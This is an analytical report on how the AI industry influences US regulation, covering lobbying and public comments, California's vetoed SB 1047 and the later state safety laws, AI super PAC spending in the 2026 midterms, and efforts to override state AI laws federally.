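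Much of this advice is given in private, but a federal agency considering a rule usually asks for written comments, which anyone can read. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these comments to examine who supplies evidence to regulators. They collected 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies, choosing only those that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. A docket is the file for a proposed rule or a request for information, including the public's replies.

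The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text. That left 2,664. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every citation from links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines the share of citations it found with the share of its finds that were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared them by type of commenter.

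Longer comments contain more citations, so the main comparison holds length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade associations cited 1.67 times as many, government bodies 2.15 times, civil society organisations 2.32 times and universities 2.40 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses did. The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations more than three times as often. Businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the formal legal argument to their associations.

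Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other organisations cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier researchers had found with the food industry. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

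Companies could capture regulators through public comments alone only if they supplied technical material that others could not match. In comments of equal length, they supplied less documented evidence than almost everyone else, which counts against capture by this route. But citations are an incomplete measure of information. A company's unpublished test results may impress an agency more than twenty citations, and businesses filed more comments than any other group. Tran and colleagues also could not measure what regulators did with the evidence. They review research on other federal rules in which Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text. In a study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

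The result does not cover influence through private channels. A company with easy access to senior officials has little reason to write a carefully referenced public comment. One would therefore expect thin comments both from an industry with little influence and from one that exerts its influence elsewhere.

### Research, jobs and the news

Academic research can reach officials as independent advice even when a company paid for it. Universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, so many researchers depend on companies for access and may choose questions that are useful to those companies. Funding can also have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because a company can find researchers who already agree with it and pay for their posts, laboratories or teaching leave, which gives their views a larger audience. Some of the experts thought think tanks work in much the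 same way. According to Birhane and colleagues, technology companies are also major sponsors of the leading conferences on AI's harms, including the one that published their own paper, though sponsorship there has evidently not kept out harsh criticism of the sponsors.

Companies also hire former government officials, who bring contacts and knowledge of how decisions are made. The hope of a well-paid job may also make officials friendlier to companies before they leave government. After a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for looser European rules.

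The experts disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to grow, because companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI laws. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in the articles they examined, six of them American. In four, officials held stakes in companies while in public office. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the articles don't show that it changed any decision. Governments also need people who understand AI, and if they refused to hire anyone from industry, they would depend even more on companies' advice.

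Media framing influences voters as well as officials. Journalists often turn to company executives as experts on AI, which lets the executives define what the story is about. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis finding that 67% of the New York Times's quotes on AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. Companies also advertise through their trade association TechNet, which spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI. Yet both experts with experience in Congress said that news outlets can be very hostile to technology companies, so being quoted often does not guarantee sympathetic coverage.

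### Power that needs no lobbying

Companies can influence governments without asking for anything, because governments depend on them for investment, jobs and technology. This influence is called structural power. A governor who expects a strict AI law to send a planned data centre to another state may drop the law before any company complains. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies.

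The studies that catalogue industry influence largely omit this route. Wei and colleagues did not list it, and Birhane and colleagues counted economic pressure only when a company made an explicit threat. This route can still stop a bill, although it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires an industry to act deliberately.

Companies' structural power over a government depends on what that government stands to lose. A company can build its next data centre in another state far more easily than it can give up the American market, so state governments are more exposed than the federal government. The type of restraint matters too. A testing requirement puts little investment at risk, and halting one company's model leaves its competitors' products available. A general halt would threaten investment, share prices and services that governments use. That threat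 grows as AI becomes a larger part of the economy, so waiting for a better political moment makes a general halt harder to impose.

The argument that restraint would hand the lead to China extends this dependence from prosperity to national security. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly tell policymakers the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. In the Senate hearings, Dally urged senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against preserving America's lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Appeals to the national interest were the third most common justification for industry-friendly policy in the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied.

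This argument may be partly correct. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese would have time to catch up, although Kokotajlo expects that they would slow down too. Officials can reach the same conclusion without lobbyists. Policymakers could test whether a company's concern is really China by offering it limits that bound Chinese developers equally and that inspectors could verify. A company that still objected would have to have another reason. Nvidia's position is already hard to reconcile with a simple concern for America's lead, since it has also pressed to sell advanced chips to China.

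The remedy depends on the kind of power involved. Disclosure rules and better-funded opponents can weaken lobbying, but they would do little to reassure an official who fears losing investment or falling behind a rival. An agreement that bound competing states or countries at the same time would address that fear, though companies could still lobby each government not to sign.

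## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed when weaker state laws passed?

California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by the same senator, SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. These three laws mainly require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, whereas SB 1047 would also have forbidden them to release a model that was too dangerous.

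### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models adapted from these, if the extra training was large enough and cost over $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have strong cybersecurity, the ability to promptly shut down every copy it controlled, and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, all before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the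 model or used it for much beyond training and testing.

Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of a model themselves, without needing official approval before release. An independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued for damages, court orders and penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

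The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and barred them from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who warned the state of a danger. Cloud companies would have had to find out whether large customers meant to train a covered model. But the bill contained no cap, licence or halt, which made it much milder than the measures in most transition plans.

### The fight over the bill

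Legislators amended SB 1047 at least six times between May and late August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Some changes addressed concerns from open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. For example, the amended bill applied the duty to shut down a model only to copies the developer still controlled.

The largest changes came in August, after Anthropic asked for amendments in a letter to Wiener. Legislators dropped a proposed new agency, the threat of perjury charges for false statements, and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that they replaced the proposed agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing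 agency. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate such risks, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it just by moving away.

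Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They objected that the testing standards it relied on did not exist yet, that it focused on speculative dangers, and that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, raised a similar concern about open models. The concern had some basis even after the amendments, because a developer would still have had to take care that lightly modified copies of its model, including copies it could no longer recall, did not cause a catastrophe.

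Supporters of SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had defied the voters, but the poll results depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes, and found roughly 60% to 70% of Californians in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce told people that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats, and found 46% against and 28% in favour. Its question was misleading,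 since few small start-ups train models that cost $100 million. But if wording can change the results this much, most voters probably had no firm view of the bill, and Newsom had little to fear from them whether he signed or vetoed it.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of all members in each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

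### Why Newsom vetoed it

The governor's stated reasons for the veto concerned the bill's design. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system was used in risky settings. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed and that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

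These objections are reasonable, but some of them also apply to SB 53, which Newsom later signed. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations, places its main duties on an even narrower group of companies, and also ignores where a model is used. It is also less adaptable than SB 1047. A state agency would have updated SB 1047's threshold every year, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

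The two decisions are consistent if Newsom's real objection was to how much the bill demanded. A crude threshold does more harm when it triggers heavy penalties and a ban on release than when it triggers only paperwork. His veto message doesn't mention open models, but two weeks earlier, at a technology conference, he had said he worried the bill would have a chilling effect on open-source developers.

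Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that the governor's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The office also said the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Industry pressure is the obvious alternative explanation, since large companies and investors asked for a veto and the CalChamber thanked Newsom the day he issued it. But Newsom didn't accept all of the companies' arguments. OpenAI mainly argued that regulation should be federal, while Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His call for more evidence and his reference to unfinished federal testing guidance are closer to the letter from the members of Congress. The members may have been repeating what companies had told them, or they may have reached the same view independently. Newsom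 also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not refusing to regulate the industry altogether.

California depends on the AI industry for taxes and jobs, and the structural power this gives the industry could have produced the veto even without lobbying. The veto message notes near the beginning that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Presidential ambition is a weak explanation for the veto, because it could lead a governor either to sign such a bill or to veto it. Many observers attribute the veto to ambition, since Newsom was already a likely presidential candidate who would need donors. But Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the strictest of the three later laws, and WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* described him as a potential presidential candidate too.

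### The laws that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state design better rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group's June 2025 report still recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also described how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about cancer.

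Wiener built SB 53 on that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the cuts lawmakers then made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

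Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business associations wanted further changes. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), almost the same as for SB 1047, but this time the governor signed the bill.

SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law does not specify how far the framework must reduce those risks. According to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so much of the law makes existing practice compulsory. It did add a constraint on the least cooperative companies, which can now be fined for not following their frameworks. But for a company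 with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provisions in two stages. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required annual audits, protected whistleblowers, and set penalties that rose with the cost of training. The version the legislature passed in June dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and fixed the penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It still prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

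New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor and legislators agree on "chapter amendments", which a second bill then enacts. Governor Kathy Hochul's draft changes to the RAISE Act crossed out the whole act and substituted the text of SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

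The sponsors of New York's bill, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores (whom an AI super PAC later campaigned against), won back some of what it had lost. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours and a new state office among their gains. They lost the prohibition on release and a test based on training cost, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to both pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and the rewritten act became law in March 2026.

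Illinois went further than either state in one respect: its SB 315 requires an annual audit by a firm that has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. TechNet objected that auditors would be making highly subjective judgements without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

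The table compares SB 1047 with the three laws. The New York column is based on the rewritten version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and a comparison of the laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

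| Provision | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, rewritten 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | No ban | No ban | No ban |
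| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer sets its own and must follow it | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Annual, from 2026 | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | As New York |
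| Largest penalties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None in the act | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None | None | None |
| Registration with the state | None | None | Every two years | Every year |
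| Main oversight | Attorney general and a new board | Emergency services office and attorney general | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The Illinois audit restores less of SB 1047 than it appears to in the table. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a law that banned dangerous releases, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it promised in its framework and still release something risky.

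### Lost restraint or a better starting point?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture gives different results for the veto and for what followed it. Newsom defined the public interest when he wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". The veto fell short of that standard because it left California without such rules for another 15 months, and the rules that followed were weak. The opponents plainly intended the veto. But no public record shows that they caused it, and a governor who sincerely agreed with the members of Congress would also have vetoed the bill.

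The case is stronger for SB 53, because the committee's analysis attributes the cuts to the opposition. Some may have been improvements. One amendment specified that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Without it, shareholder losses from a disappointing product might arguably have met the bill's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. It is harder to see how the public gained from cutting the penalty by 90%.

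Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot show how much lobbying mattered, because SB 1047 was both stricter and more fiercely opposed, and either difference could explain why it failed. The later bills suggest that leading developers have more influence than trade associations. SB 53 and SB 315 both passed despite objections from associations, and each had the backing of at least one frontier developer.

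A critic of the industry can point out that every provision that could stop a release disappeared. New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases, so the idea still had political support, but the governor removed it. A more hopeful reading is that SB 1047 changed what counted as a moderate proposal. Its veto led to the expert report, which led to SB 53. The rules then grew stricter from state to state, and OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported a bill with mandatory audits less than two years later.

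Both readings are right, because the starting point moved for disclosure rules but not for restraint. OpenAI's support for SB 315 doesn't yet show that it would accept a real limit, because the law doesn't require any company to delay or cancel a model. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction", which would spare the company a patchwork of different rules. The audits also don't start until 2028, and Congress may override state laws before then.

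A weak first law can also hold back later ones. California's SB 53 gave Hochul a ready alternative to the RAISE Act, and Bores complained that some in the industry were treating it as a ceiling. Legislators who want to build on these laws would have to start with the frameworks, whose contents companies still decide. In all three states, a developer may lower its own safety thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

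## What did the AI super PACs get for their money in 2026?

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In 2026 it spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. Bores lost, but to a candidate with similar views on AI. Of the candidates the network backed in close races, the one it spent the most on lost in November. Election results are only part of what its donors paid for, because it can also influence politicians it spends nothing against.

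### The crypto model

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation the donors dislike, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a strategist for Fairshake.

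Fairshake spends heavily to defeat some candidates in order to frighten other politicians, and its long list of cheap wins makes it look unbeatable. After the 2026 midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) divides the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. On White's figures, which cover one race fewer than Fairshake's, including the 74 wins by favourites raises the success rate from 56% to 91%.

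Ten out of 18 is close to what tossing a coin would produce, and far from dominance. The money may still have had an effect, since Fairshake may have picked difficult races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side. Brown won a Senate seat again, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national AI standard that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts its funding at $125 million, all from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's two founders. The Brockmans gave $25 million, the firm gave $50 million,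 and each founder gave $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed more than $140 million in April, a total that included affiliated groups.

A handful of investors and one executive paid for most of the industry's campaign. OpenAI said in June that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate. Brockman had promised a second $25 million, but he told staff that month that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Some OpenAI employees then said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

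Meta stayed outside the network and set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one just for California, mainly to influence state elections. Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where AI regulation was already in dispute, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Spending totals for congressional races don't include any of this state-level money.

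Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. When a committee pays a new corporation, the committee's filings may not show who finally received the money.

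Many headlines about "AI money" combine spending by two opposing networks. Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, which Anthropic backs and which wants stronger safeguards. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives a total for both sides of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million from pro-industry groups by late October, $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. By then, Leading the Future had transferred about $40 million to its two party committees. The industry's side therefore probably spent $30 million to $40 million on congressional candidates, at most half of the total.

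The industry didn't easily outspend its opponents, partly because one of the main developers was funding them. Olson's argument would lead one to expect the industry to have had a large spending advantage.

### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often don't mention AI. The same donors paid for Think Big's advertisements praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA" and American Mission's advertisements promoting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees similarly supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with advertisements suited to each party's voters.

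The people who run these campaigns evidently doubted that a candidate's views on AI would win votes for their side. Their choice of message also limits what a victory can show about public opinion on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on the Gober advertisement, which came closest to AI policy in a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, and the network could hope for his gratitude in Congress, but voters who saw the advertisement had not given it a public mandate for light regulation of AI.

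### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its top target. According to Sataua, it spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, in what became the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Other figures for the race differ because they cover different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million in support for Bores from every super PAC on the pro-safety side. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million combines what the two main networks spent for and against Bores. The largest figure, more than $40 million, covers all outside spending, including spending by groups with no connection to AI.

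The industry's network spent $8 million, but the district still chose a candidate who wants to regulate AI. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres.

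The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is hardly neutral, since Encode co-sponsored SB 1047. Bores also had at least $15 million of friendly advertising, which could explain his rise without any backlash. But if the race was as close as Calvin says, the $8 million of attacks could instead have caused his loss. Because the attacks, support and publicity came in the same campaign, we can't tell from the result what effect each had.

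Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to claim credit for electing a vocal champion of AI regulation. Lasher may vote much as Bores would have, but he has less reason to make AI his main cause.

### The general election

After the New York race, the industry's network became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

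Unpopularity is a plausible reason for spending in safe seats, but under the Fairshake model much of the money would have gone there anyway. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election. The two networks had already spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt.

The table lists the main spending in notable general-election races, as counted by Sataua and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money was spent on the same candidate's primary.

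| Race | Industry side | Pro-regulation side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
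| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The industry's side won one of its four bets, and the pro-regulation side won three of its five. Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. All three bets that favoured a Democrat succeeded, while five of the six that favoured a Republican failed. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. A network that had spent more of its money to help Democrats would have looked far more powerful, whatever its views on AI.

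White's widely quoted totals for competitive races, $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, are even weaker evidence about AI spending. They include crypto money, and the Ohio Senate race alone accounts for most of the losing total.

The South Carolina race is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate who receives it. Graham lost in November by 4.4 percentage points to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters in other places rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Republicans were losing across the country that year. Graham had also won her primary runoff with the industry's support, so the money did not repel enough Republican primary voters to defeat her.

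In an October interview with Politico, published in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), Sam Altman said AI companies' spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. He didn't think political money would improve people's attitude to AI, and said the industry had to solve the problems that really worried them. Altman was also trying to distance OpenAI from the investors behind Leading the Future. His remark was mostly about public opinion, and a super PAC that doesn't make AI more popular can still make legislators nervous.

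### Did the money scare anyone?

Counting wins and losses is a poor way to measure influence. A safe incumbent who receives $300,000 would have won without it, so the victory isn't evidence that the donor can sway voters. But the money may still be good value as a way to gain access, since the incumbent may take the donor's calls and will be in Congress when an AI bill comes up.

Deterrence is even harder to see, because it consists of bills that nobody introduces. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the super PACs' strategies are partly meant to send a signal to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future is signalling that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. This is Stigler's argument about making enemies of organised industries, applied to campaign spending.

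The $125 million that Leading the Future raised would pay for about 15 campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. If 100 members of Congress sponsored a strict AI bill together, the network could afford to attack about one in seven of them, but it would almost certainly attack a lone sponsor. The threat is therefore greatest for whoever acts first, and the entrepreneurial politics that Wilson described depends on someone being willing to act first. State legislators are even more exposed, because their campaigns cost far less and a small part of the fund would overwhelm one.

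Most of the lawmakers who have spoken publicly were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate, won his June contest and promised to keep working on AI. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Illinois passed SB 315 the same year Leading the Future was spending across the country.

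These cases are evidence against a general climate of fear, but they are a biased sample, because politicians gain by publicizing their defiance of the industry and have good reason to blame a crowded calendar if they drop a bill out of fear. The Illinois law is also weak evidence because leading developers supported it.

A ban on dangerous releases is a harder test. New York's legislature passed its ban two months before Leading the Future launched, and Hochul removed it four months after the launch. Deterrence could explain the removal, but so could ordinary lobbying or the example of SB 53. Researchers could learn more by checking whether legislators who faced contested primaries sponsored fewer strict AI bills after August 2025 than those in safe seats.

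The money deters politicians only if they believe it can end their careers. White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress came largely from this fear, and that its losses in November have reduced that leverage. The same should apply to AI money, but a legislator thinking about sponsoring a strict bill may care less about Lasher's platform or the loss in South Carolina than about what happened to Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, became the industry's main target and is not going to Congress.

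## How far has the push to override state AI laws got?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, although President Trump, senior Republicans and the donors behind Leading the Future wanted one. Since mid-2025 supporters of an override had tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and two bipartisan House proposals. Their clearest gain came in Colorado, which weakened its own law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

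### How Washington can override a state

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it overrides, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. An express clause may set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which permits them. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would leave that deadline in force and override only state deadlines longer than 15 days.

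Congress can also attach conditions to federal money, so that a state must choose between a grant and its AI law. The law stays in force in any state that gives up the grant.

A third tool is a lawsuit. In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws burden trade between states so heavily that the Constitution forbids them. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, considers the argument weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses over outsiders. A 1970 case lets judges strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but that case concerned an Arizona rule on where to pack cantaloupes, which the court distinguished from safety laws. To strike down New York's RAISE Act on this basis,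 a judge would have to decide that the act does little for safety, although the state's legislature concluded the opposite.

The Justice Department can also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. But few federal AI regulations exist, and Bullock points out that companies could have brought such cases themselves. As of December 2025, he knew of none against the best-known state laws.

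An executive order cannot void a state law, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can tell them to sue, withhold money or propose legislation, but they still need a legal basis for whatever they do. The same limit applies to plans that begin with an executive order, such as Aguirre's pause on large training runs.

### The moratorium, the defence bill and the order

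The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed as part of the 2025 budget bill. Its backers used federal broadband grants to reward states that complied and threaten those that didn't. Because child safety advocates have influence in both parties, the final version tried to exempt laws on child online safety.

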